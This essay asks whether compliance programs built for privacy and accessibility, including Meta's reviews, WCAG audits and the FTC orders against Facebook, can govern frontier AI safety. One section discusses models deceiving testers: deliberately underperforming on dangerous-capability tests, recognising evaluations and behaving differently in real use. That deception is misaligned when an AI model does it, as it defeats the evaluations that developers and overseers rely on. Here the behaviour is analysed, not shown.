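# Can Compliance Programs Built for Privacy, Security and Accessibility Handle Frontier AI Safety?

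## How compliance programs work and what frontier AI asks of them

A compliance program is the people, rules, reviews, records and audits through which a company tries to meet an obligation and show that it has met it. Large technology companies run such programs for privacy (what they may do with people's data), security (keeping intruders out) and accessibility (making products usable by people with disabilities). In 2021 Microsoft wrote that its governance of artificial intelligence "borrows the hub-and-spoke model" from those three fields. In this model, a central office writes policy and handles hard cases, while appointed staff in product teams apply the policy. Some companies have since extended such programs to cover the severe risks of their most capable AI models, including models that may mislead the people testing them. Whether the older design can handle these risks depends on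 its assumptions, which are easiest to see in an ordinary case.

### One feature, from policy to incident report

Suppose a photo-sharing company wants to add a feature that compares the times and places stored in people's photos and suggests albums to share with friends who were at the same event. The company is fictional, but most of the steps below come from *Privacy progress update*, Meta's account of its own program.

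Long before the product team has its idea, a central policy office reads the privacy laws of the countries where the app operates and turns them into internal requirements that an engineer can act on. Meta has hundreds of these requirements, including one to delete a user's data within a set time after the user asks.

The team's first contact with the program is a questionnaire about what data the feature will use, where the results will be stored and for how long, and who inside the company can see them. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026), who heads product compliance and privacy at Meta, recalls experts spending hours on such forms before a review could begin. Protti says that AI now fills in much of the paperwork and usually makes a first pass, while people check its accuracy and concentrate on the novel cases.

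Next, a specialist appointed to this part of the business checks the answers against the requirements. She asks for two changes. The feature must stay off until a user switches it on, and deleting a photo must also delete whatever the app inferred from it. She also notices that the company would learn from the feature which people were together and when, although no user supplied that information. The requirements do not cover this, so she escalates it to senior experts, who allow the suggestions but forbid the company to keep a list of who met whom. At Meta, such decisions become requirements themselves, so the next team with a similar idea already has an answer.

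Once the team has made the changes, a named manager must approve the feature before it can ship. This check is called the launch review. In a criminal investigation, prosecutors use the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) to judge a company's program. One of its questions is whether the people who give such approvals know what misconduct to look for, and when and how to escalate a concern.

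The record of this process includes the form, the specialist's conditions, the senior experts' ruling, the approver's name and a test result showing that deletion worked. Months later, an auditor samples launches, reviews their files, and checks whether the sign-off came before the release and whether the deletion control still runs. A control is a specific safeguard or procedure whose operation someone can check, such as an access limit or a required sign-off. Some programs add an attestation, in which an outside assessor gives an opinion on whether the evidence supports management's statements about its controls.

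Then an engineer discovers that a backup system has kept the locations from deleted photos for six weeks, and she files an incident report. A response team identifies the affected users, fixes the fault and notifies those users where appropriate. The case stays open until someone attaches evidence of the fix. If a gap in the rules caused the fault, the policy office writes a new rule.

Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices every month. A program can handle that volume only because most cases are similar to earlier ones.

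### The three lines

Auditors use a standard division of these jobs called the three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) set it out in a position paper that treats the lines as roles, regardless of the organization chart. The first line, here the photo team, makes and runs the product and owns its risks. The second line, here the privacy office, supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and answers to the board of directors.

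A third line is needed because the second can never be fully independent. The IIA argues that the second line's advice and objections feed into management's decisions, which makes it part of management no matter whom it reports to. A privacy office that helped design the deletion control, for example, is badly placed to judge how good that control is. Internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of such decisions and by declining to vouch for anything they were recently responsible for. They also need free access to people and data, since management could otherwise limit the audit by choosing what to hand over. The paper's successor, published in July 2026 as one of The IIA's *Statements of Position*, is written mainly for boards and keeps internal audit as the independent third line.

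The specialist who reviewed the photo feature does not fit neatly into this scheme because she does second-line work from inside a first-line team, which the IIA permits. She knows the product far better than anyone in the central office could, but she also works alongside people who have a launch date to meet, which may make her less independent.

For AI companies, the scheme has the more basic use of making clear who is responsible for risks. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposed it because it was often unclear whether this was the job of the researchers and engineers or of the legal and compliance department.

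### Frontier models, severe risks and deception

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as summarizing a contract, writing software and operating a computer. Its developers train this behavior into the model rather than writing it line by line. They run large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably and that the inner workings of the models remain poorly understood. The photo team could answer its questionnaire because it had designed the feature and could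 read the code. A frontier developer has to find many of its answers through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists three technical areas in which people commonly expect catastrophic harm: weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behavior.

With chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the worry is that a model could give a novice help that once only an expert could provide. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule this out. In cybersecurity, a model that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them is as useful to a defender who finds the flaws first as it is to an attacker, so a developer cannot solve the problem simply by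 removing the ability. Autonomy, the capacity to carry out long tasks with little human oversight, makes AI agents worth paying for, but it also means that a mistake can go further before anybody steps in.

Developers also track loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Greater autonomy, an ability that developers can try to measure in models today, might make this outcome possible.

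A model deceives a tester when its behavior gives the tester a false belief about what it can do or how it will act. It might do badly on purpose in a test of weapons knowledge, so that the developer concludes it lacks that knowledge. It might also follow its instructions throughout a test and depart from them in real use. Neither example requires the model to be conscious or malicious. A better test will correct a false result caused by bad test design, but it may not correct one caused by the model's own behavior, because the model may find a better way to evade it.

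This differs from test awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is evaluating it, because a model could recognize a test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. But awareness makes the second kind of deception much easier. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common both for models to distinguish tests from real use and for them to exploit loopholes in tests. Either behavior could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed until after release.

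### Five working assumptions

The photo feature got through its program with little trouble because five conditions held that nobody at the company needed to state. Any program that takes on frontier models needs to ask whether each of them still holds.

1. Requirements hold still. The rule about deleting data within a set time is the same rule on the day the team designs the feature and on the day the auditor tests it. Privacy laws do change, and there are hundreds of them around the world, as Protti notes, but each change arrives as a text that the policy office can read and translate. Can a company write a requirement that lasts for a model whose successor may have abilities that nobody has yet described?

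2. An outsider can check the evidence. Anyone with a web browser can find out whether the images on a page carry the text descriptions that a blind person's software reads aloud. What would an outsider need in order to check a developer's claim that its model could not help someone build a weapon? At the least, access to the model and to the tests, and a developer has commercial and security reasons to guard both.

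3. The company can list the harms in advance. A security team can write down most of the ways in which a customer database leaks: a stolen password, an unpatched server, a contractor with too much access. The questionnaire is that list turned into questions, and it catches little that its writers did not think of. How complete can such a list be for a model that people will put to uses its developer never considered?

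4. The thing under review does not react to the review. A login system that demands a second password demands it of the auditor and the thief alike. People are less dependable, since a nervous manager can tidy the files the week before an audit, and auditors know to look for that. Does a model belong with the login system or with the manager?

5. Review comes before harm. Meta finishes its risk review before a new feature appears on anyone's phone, so a problem that the reviewer catches has not yet hurt a user. With a frontier model it is less obvious where "before" is. Developers run models inside the company, in tests and in research, ahead of any release, and Gomez and colleagues count theft, internal misuse and harmful autonomous action among the dangers of that period. Would a gate at launch stand in the right place?

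These questions apply to the older programs too. An assumption can be customary in privacy or security without ever having been entirely true there.

### Reusing the organization and proving the model safe

Proposals to extend compliance programs to frontier AI can mean two things that are easy to confuse. One is that a company can reuse its trained staff, review gates, records and escalation routes. The other is that a model that has gone through this process is safe.

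The first claim is modest and plausible, because little about a sign-off or an escalation route is specific to privacy. Meta has already expanded its privacy review into a risk review that also covers safety and security. A manager who can hold back a photo feature could also hold back a model, if the company grants the same authority over a product worth far more money.

The second claim needs different support, and Gomez and colleagues' classification of audits helps to show why. A governance audit examines who may approve a release, who may override a safeguard and whether bad news reaches the board. A system audit checks whether access limits, logging and incident response work. They judge that established audit methods and skills carry over well to both. A model audit checks whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model really does. This requires scarce specialists, and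 the assurance it gives weakens quickly as models change and users find new ways around the safeguards.

Suppose the photo company trains a frontier model and sends it through the same gates. The weapons evaluation finds nothing alarming. The specialist writes up the result, the senior experts agree, an executive signs, and a year later an auditor confirms that every step happened in the right order. The model could still be dangerous if the evaluation missed the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, because evaluators often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. This was less of a problem for the photo feature, because showing that the deletion control worked came close to showing that the data was gone.

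The U.S. Department of Justice does not treat a compliance program as proof of safety either. It accepts that no program can prevent every crime, and that an offense does not by itself show that a program was ineffective. Its prosecutors consider, among other things, whether the program has prevented or detected other misconduct. That seems a fair way to judge how a company handles bribery, but it works poorly for harms that might be catastrophic the first time they occur. For such harms, a company has no long run of smaller cases from which to build a record, and one miss could outweigh all the successes.

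A compliance program's organization still matters, because an alarming test result protects nobody if it reaches a researcher who has no one to tell, or an executive whom no one can overrule. Files, interviews and a sample of past decisions can show that a company's gates work as its policy describes, but to show that a model is safe, the company needs tests that would have come out differently if the model were dangerous.

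## Accessibility: checking a product against a published standard

Of the three older fields, accessibility comes closest to having tests of that kind. A blind person uses a website through a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, and someone who cannot hold a mouse may navigate with only the keyboard. Whether the page works for them depends largely on details of code and design that anyone can inspect. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) list what to inspect. The World Wide Web Consortium, the body behind many of the web's technical standards, publishes them for free.

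### From a goal to a number

WCAG starts from four goals. People must be able to perceive a page's content, operate its controls and understand both, and the page must be robust enough to work with screen readers and similar aids. These goals are too general to audit a page against, so the guidelines break each one down into success criteria, which are statements that are either true or false of a given page. For example, criterion 2.1.2 prohibits keyboard traps, which are places that a person using only the keyboard can enter but not leave.

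Each criterion is assigned a level, from A (the most basic) through AA to AAA (the strictest). A page conforms at level AA only if it meets every A and AA criterion, and most laws require AA. The auditors described in the UK Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) work from a list of 55 criteria at those two levels.

Criterion 1.4.3 deals with pale text, which people with low vision struggle to read. It sets a minimum for this ratio:

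contrast = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the luminance (roughly, the brightness) of the lighter color and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white therefore has a contrast of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21 to 1. Normal-size text needs at least 4.5 to 1.

Suppose a designer picks the grey #767676 for text on a white page. The three pairs of digits give the amounts of red, green and blue in base 16, so each colour is at 118 out of 255. WCAG's formula converts this to a luminance of about 0.1812, so the contrast is 1.05 / 0.2312, or about 4.54, and the text passes. The next lighter grey, #777777, fails because its luminance is about 0.1845, which gives a contrast of 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48.

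The line has to fall somewhere, even though hardly anyone could see the difference between those two greys and a reader who struggles with one will struggle with the other. Because it falls at a published number, the designer, a customer and an opposing lawyer will all get the same answer. Checking the page also doesn't change its grey. On these two of the five working assumptions, accessibility does about as well as any field could. The nearest counterpart in frontier AI is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. These levels are described in words, which leave much more room for argument than a ratio.

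### How the guidelines became law

WCAG is binding only where a law or contract adopts it. In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their technology, including what they buy, accessible to employees and the public. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments. In April 2024 the Department of Justice adopted WCAG 2.1 at level AA as the standard for their websites and apps, and gave governments serving 50,000 people or more until April 24, 2026, to comply.

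Four days before that date, the Department of Justice postponed it. *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives the larger governments until April 26, 2027, and smaller ones and special districts until April 26, 2028. The Department of Health and Human Services also gave the hospitals, doctors and others it funds an extra year, moving their first deadline to May 2027 (HHS, 2026). Opponents of both delays sued, arguing that the agencies had broken the law on how rules are made (Disability Scoop, *Trump Administration Sued Over Delay Of Accessibility Rules*, 2026). In November, *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) still treated the extended Title II dates as the ones to plan for.

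The Department of Justice explained that it had overestimated the staff and technology available to local governments. One school association had warned that rushing would lead to box-checking. The Department also objected that the official WCAG page links to supporting pages that can change at any time without notice. That objection seems weak, because the criteria are in a fixed edition from June 2018, and the 4.5 to 1 contrast minimum is even older. So far only the deadline has changed, but the requirements may change too, since HHS plans to use the extra year to reconsider the "substantive requirements" of its rule.

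In Europe the law reaches further into private business. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025, to companies that sell certain products and services to consumers, including online shops and banks. It sets goals and leaves the detail to a European standard, EN 301 549. If a company meets the standard, authorities presume it has met the law (a "presumption of conformity"). The current version is based on WCAG 2.1. In September 2026 the standards bodies published a new version based on WCAG 2.2, and Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) expects it to take legal effect on December 16, when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. That would give companies about three months with the final text before it binds them. Older products have until 2030, according to Level Access' *EAA compliance in 2026* (2026).

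### What the seller writes and what the buyer checks

An office buying payroll software cannot easily test dozens of accessibility criteria on hundreds of screens, so it asks the seller whether the product meets them. Sellers usually answer on the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), which lists the criteria. For each one, the seller states whether the product supports it, partly supports it or does not support it, and explains any exceptions. The completed form is called an accessibility conformance report. Sellers generally write these reports themselves, although some hire a specialist.

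Buyers use the reports to shortlist products, compare bids and decide what to write into the contract. A vendor can lose a sale over a bad answer. iQuasar's *Accessibility as a "Hard" Requirement* (2026), a post on a forum for federal contractors, warns that a technically superior product could lose a bid because of its interface.

This works only if somebody checks the vendors' answers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, surveys federal agencies every year about Section 508. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, agencies describe vendors' conformance reports as inconsistent or unreliable. While 48 percent of agencies almost always put accessibility requirements into their requests for bids, only 30 percent almost always test what the vendor delivers, and about a quarter rarely or never do. A vendor that overstates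 its product's accessibility therefore has a fair chance of going unchallenged.

### How many pages pass

Every year WebAIM, an accessibility organization at Utah State University, runs the home pages of the top one million websites through an automated checker called WAVE. The tool examines each page after its scripts and styles have loaded and counts errors that very probably violate WCAG at level A or AA (WebAIM, 2025).

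In February 2026 the checker found such failures on 95.9 percent of home pages. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, compares this with 97.8 percent in 2019 and a low of 94.8 percent in 2025, and suspects that the latest rise is normal variation. The rise in errors per page, from 51 to 56.1 in a year, is harder to attribute to chance. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* concludes that the web has become less accessible. Pages also grew, from an average of 1,257 elements (images, links, buttons and so on) to 1,437, according to survey figures cited by Lancaster and Cutmore (2026) in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. Errors per element therefore fell slightly, from about 4.1 to 3.9 percent, but a person who has to get through the whole page still encounters more errors on average.

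Six kinds of defect make up 96 percent of the errors. The most widespread is low-contrast text, which appears on 83.9 percent of the leading sites' home pages, although a designer can check contrast with a single division.

For decades, federal agencies have been legally required to make their technology accessible, and their results are also poor. GSA puts their average conformance at 1.96 on a 5-point scale, and only 37 percent of their most-viewed public web pages fully conform. Agencies supply these figures themselves, and GSA cautions that those testing a narrow selection of their technology often report higher conformance rates than those testing broadly.

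### What automated tools miss

WebAIM's figures understate the problem, because a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible. The UK's monitoring gives a rough idea of how much automated checks miss. Between January 2022 and September 2024, the Government Digital Service tested 1,203 public sector websites, most of them with a simplified method. In this method, an auditor runs an automated checker on a few pages, then looks by hand for common barriers the tool is likely to miss. For example, the auditor presses the Tab key through each page to see whether every link is reachable and the current position stays visible, and enlarges the page to 400 percent to see whether any text disappears.

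Five of these hand-checked criteria account for about 43 percent of all issues in the simplified tests. A tool might have caught some of those issues, but the method also leaves out many criteria that need human judgment. For instance, software can confirm that an image has a text description, but a person has to check whether the description fits the image.

The company accessiBe sold website owners an automated plug-in, accessWidget, as if this gap did not exist. Its advertising promised compliance with WCAG and the ADA "in 48 hours for only $490 per year", according to the government's complaint, as quoted by the law firm Fredrikson. In January 2025 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which takes action against deceptive advertising, alleged that the WCAG claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. According to the complaint, the plug-in had in a number of cases failed on basic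 parts of a page such as menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had formatted articles and reviews on other websites to look like independent opinions, without disclosing its ties to the reviewers.

accessiBe settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's final order requires the company to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website compliant or keep it so. The published standard made this case much easier to bring. Anyone could compare a page running accessWidget with WCAG, whereas a vague promise to make websites "more inclusive" would have given the FTC little to test.

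### Enforcement and the people affected

Defenders of standards can reply that the average home page is a poor test of them, because most sites face little pressure to conform. Where governments have applied pressure, the results are better. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, home pages on .gov domains averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 51 overall. Some of that gap may have other causes. For example, government sites carry little advertising, and pages with advertising tend to have more errors.

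The UK offers stronger evidence because its monitors retested the websites. Regulations from 2018 already required the monitored public bodies to have accessible websites, but the monitors still found problems on nearly all of them. They sent each organization a report, normally allowed 12 weeks for repairs and then tested again. Organizations fixed 55 percent of the 29,787 issues during this process. In 68 percent of completed cases, they had fixed the problems or had a short-term plan to finish, up from 59 percent in the previous period. The rules had stayed the same, but now somebody checked the websites and could refer cases to an enforcement body. The repairs came after the barriers had already kept people out. Late repairs still help later visitors, but they would not help after a catastrophe.

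Purchasing rules have a weaker record. GSA reports that agencies that built accessibility reviews into their approval of new software spotted risks earlier. But across all agencies, higher purchasing scores were not associated with noticeably better conformance.

GSA also compared agencies' overall process (their policies, purchasing and testing) with their results. Of the 36 agencies that scored above the midpoint for process, 16 also scored above it for conformance. Only three of the 24 agencies with weaker process did. Good results were therefore rare without a good process, but more than half of the agencies with a good process still had poor results. Repair deadlines seem to be an easy remedy. About 70 percent of agencies set none, and most of the agencies with deadlines report meeting them.

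European authorities have so far enforced their new accessibility law gently. Level Access, which sells accessibility services, counts 84 proceedings in Austria and no penalties. It also reports that four Czech companies were fined €800 to €1,000 for not publishing an accessibility statement. The first known fines under the Act were therefore for missing paperwork rather than for an inaccessible shop.

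On June 4, 2026, a French court ordered the supermarket chain Carrefour to make its grocery website and app fully accessible within six months or pay €500 for each day of delay. The evidence was Carrefour's own audit, which showed 71.21 percent conformity, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Carrefour argued that the court should consider only whether people with disabilities could use the service, but the court required it to meet every criterion in the accessibility standard.

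That is sensible for a court, which needs a question with a definite answer. It would still be good for compliance programs to ask Carrefour's question as well, but few do. Only 12 to 17 percent of US agencies, depending on the type of product, test with disabled users before release. A participant in a survey that Lancaster and Cutmore cite could often finish a task, "but only by taking on extra effort or workarounds". Checking the page against a list might not reveal that effort.

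In a comment on WebAIM's article, a reader who builds computer aids for disabled people gives the example of cookie notices, which ask for consent before a visitor can read a page. Someone who needs 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer onto a button has to do so again on almost every new site. The notice may have perfect text contrast and a proper label on every button, so the surest way for a company to discover the problem is to watch such a person try to use the site.

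## Privacy: Facebook's program under US government orders

An accessibility auditor can check a web page against a published list of requirements, but no such list covers most of what an American company does with personal data. The US government has therefore sometimes ordered a company to build a privacy program and pay an outsider to examine it. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has been under such orders since 2012.

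### The 2012 order

In 2012 the FTC alleged that Facebook had disregarded its users' privacy settings when it shared their data with other companies. Facebook settled by consenting to an order that included a privacy program, certain disclosures to consumers and an independent auditor, according to Judge Randolph's appeals court opinion in *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025). Google had accepted a similar order a year earlier.

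FTC officials expected a lot from the auditors. David Vladeck, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said the auditors would make sure the companies kept the promises in their privacy policies. In a letter to a human rights group, the agency wrote that Facebook's auditor would have to certify that the company's controls had adequately protected users' information throughout each two-year period.

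In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, a draft paper published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Gray (2018) points out that the orders arguably did not require reasonable privacy protection. They required a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks. To punish a company under such an order, the government would have to prove in court that the program's design was unreasonable, and there was no agreed standard for what counted as reasonable. The orders' effectiveness therefore depended heavily on the outside assessments.

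### What the auditor concluded

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's program for the two years from February 2015 to February 2017. It concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, obtained a redacted copy of the assessment through a public records request in 2018. By then it was publicly known that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users.

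The data came from a personality quiz app, which collected information about each person who installed it and about their Facebook friends, even if those friends had never used it. Facebook's platform allowed apps to do this at the time. The quiz's developer then broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica.

Most of the collection took place in 2014, before PwC's two-year period began, so PwC can hardly be blamed for failing to stop it. But Facebook learned of the transfer well within that period, in December 2015, when *The Guardian* reported it. This was probably the most informative incident available to an auditor examining whether Facebook controlled what outside apps did with its users' data. PwC may have discussed it in a redacted passage, but if so, the discussion did not change the conclusion.

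### How an attestation works

Gray's paper helps explain how a competent auditor can reach such a conclusion while following the profession's rules. The FTC's orders called for an "assessment" without defining the term well, and Google and Facebook both chose an attestation, which takes management's own statements as its starting point.

Google's first assessment covered all its products together, including search, email, YouTube and self-driving cars. The redacted report was 22 pages long and sorted everything Google knew about its users into three categories. A later report left out Motorola's compliance for more than a year after Google had bought the company.

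Management then writes down its controls and selects the criteria by which the auditor will judge them. The accountants' professional body had published a detailed set of privacy principles with sample controls, but it only recommended them. Google and Facebook used checklists of their own. In Gray's summary, Google's had seven points:

1. Google has a written, comprehensive privacy program.
2. Specific employees work on it.
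3. Google has a process for assessing privacy risks and tries to reduce them.
4. It has procedures for dealing with the risks it identifies.
5. It monitors how effective the program is.
6. It has contracts with outside parties that are capable of protecting privacy.
7. It adjusts the program when its business changes.

The auditor had to find evidence for each point. It confirmed, for instance, that Google had a public privacy policy, trained some of its employees in privacy and gave managers a form to fill in when a privacy issue arose. Auditors call this "testing", but the effort involved varies widely. An "inquiry" test can consist of asking employees whether management's statement is true.

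Finally, the auditor signs an opinion. Google's assessor judged the company's controls against the privacy program that management had described in an attachment, and found that they gave reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. A company could satisfy all seven points while collecting far more data than its users realized.

Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certificate to a high jump in which the company builds its own bar, records how high it is and how it plans to clear it, and then jumps. The certifier confirms the jump. The expert would have trusted the certificate more if companies published their requirements and risk assessments, because then everyone could see how high the bar was. The redactions in Google's and Facebook's reports make it difficult to see how high their bars were.

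Another expert in the paper illustrates the alternative with passwords. An examiner who tries to create an account with a weak password learns whether the company's policy requiring strong ones works, while an examiner who checks only whether the policy exists does not.

The problem is worst for risks that management has not noticed, because an examination built on management's statements will seldom find them. According to Gray, most of the FTC's privacy cases began with something a company had overlooked or not properly disclosed, rather than with deliberate wrongdoing. One remedy is a data-flow map, which traces each kind of personal information from collection to everyone who receives it. Gray saw no sign of one in either company's assessments. A map of Facebook's data in 2014 would have shown information about users' friends leaving through thousands of small apps, which might have led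 someone to ask where it went next.

Gray worked from redacted documents, so some of what seems to be missing may have been redacted. Gray does not reject attestations altogether, writing that one with sufficiently specific controls would "look very much like an audit", and suggests assessing each product line separately and having assessors report directly to the FTC. Ireland's data protection authority showed that a more searching review was possible when it examined Facebook in 2011 and 2012 and required 45 specific changes.

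### A stronger order

In 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order by continuing to ignore users' privacy settings. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which a federal court approved in April 2020. Two FTC commissioners dissented on policy grounds, and outside groups told the court that the settlement was too lenient. The judge thought it went far enough but warned that further violations would bring a harsher penalty.

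The new order lasts 20 years and spreads responsibility much more widely. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board of directors and appoint compliance officers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify compliance every quarter. The privacy program has to address ten areas. An assessor approved by the FTC reports after the first six months and then every two years, and must identify "any gaps or weaknesses".

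The biggest improvement was in how the assessor worked. The consulting firm Protiviti, which did the first assessment, said that it had not relied on management's assertions. Swift (2021) reported in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* that Protiviti based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. This meant that Facebook was no longer the only one setting the standard.

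Protiviti's 230-page report, finished in June 2021, was much more critical of Facebook than PwC's had been. Protiviti found gaps and weaknesses and wrote that "substantial additional work is required". It also called the program's scope and structure "logical and appropriately comprehensive" and found that the key foundations of an effective program were in place, "although their maturity and completeness vary".

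In Facebook's public response, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti emphasized the program's foundations and wrote that the recommendations were what one would expect for a complex program at such an early stage. That is fair, since the assessment covered the first six months of a 20-year order. Protti also said that Facebook agreed with the areas for improvement, which included making the central privacy office more independent, documenting compliance better and using more automation.

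Independence was a problem. Protti, the compliance officer designated under the order, reported to the chief technology officer, who reported to Zuckerberg. Facebook described its program as three lines of defense, with the outside assessor as the third line, a role normally given to internal audit. The assessor reported every two years, so it could not easily do the same job.

The public still cannot tell how serious the gaps were because Facebook and the FTC redacted the details before releasing the summary to the news service MLex. Swift attributes the redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court decision, which requires the FTC to accept a company's claim that information is confidential unless the agency can prove that the company does not treat it as confidential. The 2020 order therefore provided far better evidence to the regulator but little more to Facebook's users.

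### The attempt to tighten it

In May 2023 the FTC responded to Protiviti's findings by proposing a temporary pause on new features, limits on Meta's use of minors' data, and restrictions on facial recognition. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* says that the breadth and significance of the deficiencies posed substantial risks to the public, and that this was the third time the agency had needed to address Meta's privacy and security. The FTC also accused Meta of misleading parents about the Messenger Kids app and misrepresenting how much user data it gave to app developers, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*.

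Meta called the action a "political stunt" and denied violating the order. In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy*, it objected that the FTC was relying on an assessment of the program's first six months, even though auditors had already spent more than 200,000 hours on the next one and it was almost ready. Meta also said the specific faults were old coding errors that it had found, fixed and disclosed itself. One had let some children in group chats and video calls reach friends of their approved contacts whom their own parents had not approved. Another had let some apps keep receiving data after 90 days without use, a cutoff Meta had introduced voluntarily.

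Some of this is persuasive. No company can prevent every bug, and compliance programs are meant to find and report a company's own mistakes. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* notes that even Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who voted to start the proceeding, questioned whether the limits on minors' data were closely enough related to the earlier violations.

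The dispute also shows that if a regulator uses a frank assessment to justify new restrictions, companies have a reason to want a less frank assessor. The FTC's power to approve the assessor helps, but it does not remove that incentive. Still, a frank assessment would be of little use if the regulator could never act on it.

Several courts have considered whether the FTC can act. A district judge decided that he had no jurisdiction over the agency's proceeding. In a separate lawsuit, Judge Randolph Moss refused in March 2024 to block the proceeding on constitutional grounds, and an appeals court declined to pause it later that month (Fortune, 2024).

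On January 10, 2025, in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the FTC rejected Meta's arguments against its authority to modify the order, including the argument that a settlement is a contract that one side cannot rewrite. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the agency's chairman later that month, agreed with the result. But in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he criticized colleagues for describing the change as "enforcement". He wrote that only a court can force a company to obey an order, while modifying an order changes what the company has to obey.

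Four months later, an appeals court gave Meta a partial victory. Randolph, writing for three judges, held that the detailed terms of the 2020 settlement were part of the district court's order, so the district court has jurisdiction over them. The judges sent the case back for that court to consider Meta's objections. In April 2026 the government asked the court to reject Meta's renewed motion, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the law allows the FTC to modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Meta's lawyer has since told the judge that only the court can oversee the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

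More than three and a half years after the FTC proposed its changes, the two sides are still arguing over who may make them. A fixed requirement is convenient for an auditor, but this one stayed in place even though the FTC believed it was not working. AI developers released and replaced several generations of models during the same period.

A state court dealt with Cambridge Analytica more directly. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading people about privacy. The case also covered content moderation, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The jury counted more than 43 million violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. Vanian's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the judge arrived at $219.5 billion, then reduced it to $25 billion, five times the federal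 settlement. Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal.

The question in the New Mexico case was whether Facebook's public statements were true. Gray had complained that the assessors never seemed to collect and check such statements, apart from the official privacy policy. A jury could check them without deciding whether the company's privacy program was reasonably designed.

### Paperwork or protection

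Facebook is one company, and an unusual one. Researchers who have studied privacy programs more broadly disagree about whether they protect people.

The pessimistic account began with employment law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that US civil rights laws banned discrimination without explaining how employers should comply. Employers responded with written policies, training and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread as the accepted way of complying. Judges eventually treated these measures as evidence that an employer was behaving fairly. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because the organizations subject to a law end up defining what it means.

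Edelman and colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) by analyzing a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked power and when they had to rule on something that could not be observed directly. The result is usually called symbolic compliance, meaning policies, training and paperwork that take the place of the protection a law was meant to secure.

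Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to privacy. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and other technologists about how they designed products, and lawyers who drafted privacy notices. Privacy barely figured in much of the design work, and the technologists who did consider it often thought of it narrowly, such as encrypting data or giving users notice. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on internal documents and interviews with scores of technology workers, explain how this can continue under apparently strong laws. Someone in the company turns a broad duty to protect privacy into specific tasks, such as completing an impact assessment. The company then treats completing those tasks as the goal and uses the records of them to defend itself.

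Regulators can contribute to this. In a 2015 case against the identity-protection company LifeLock, one FTC commissioner dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Under that approach, the assessor's approval would have settled the question the FTC was supposed to investigate, which is close to what Edelman found among judges.

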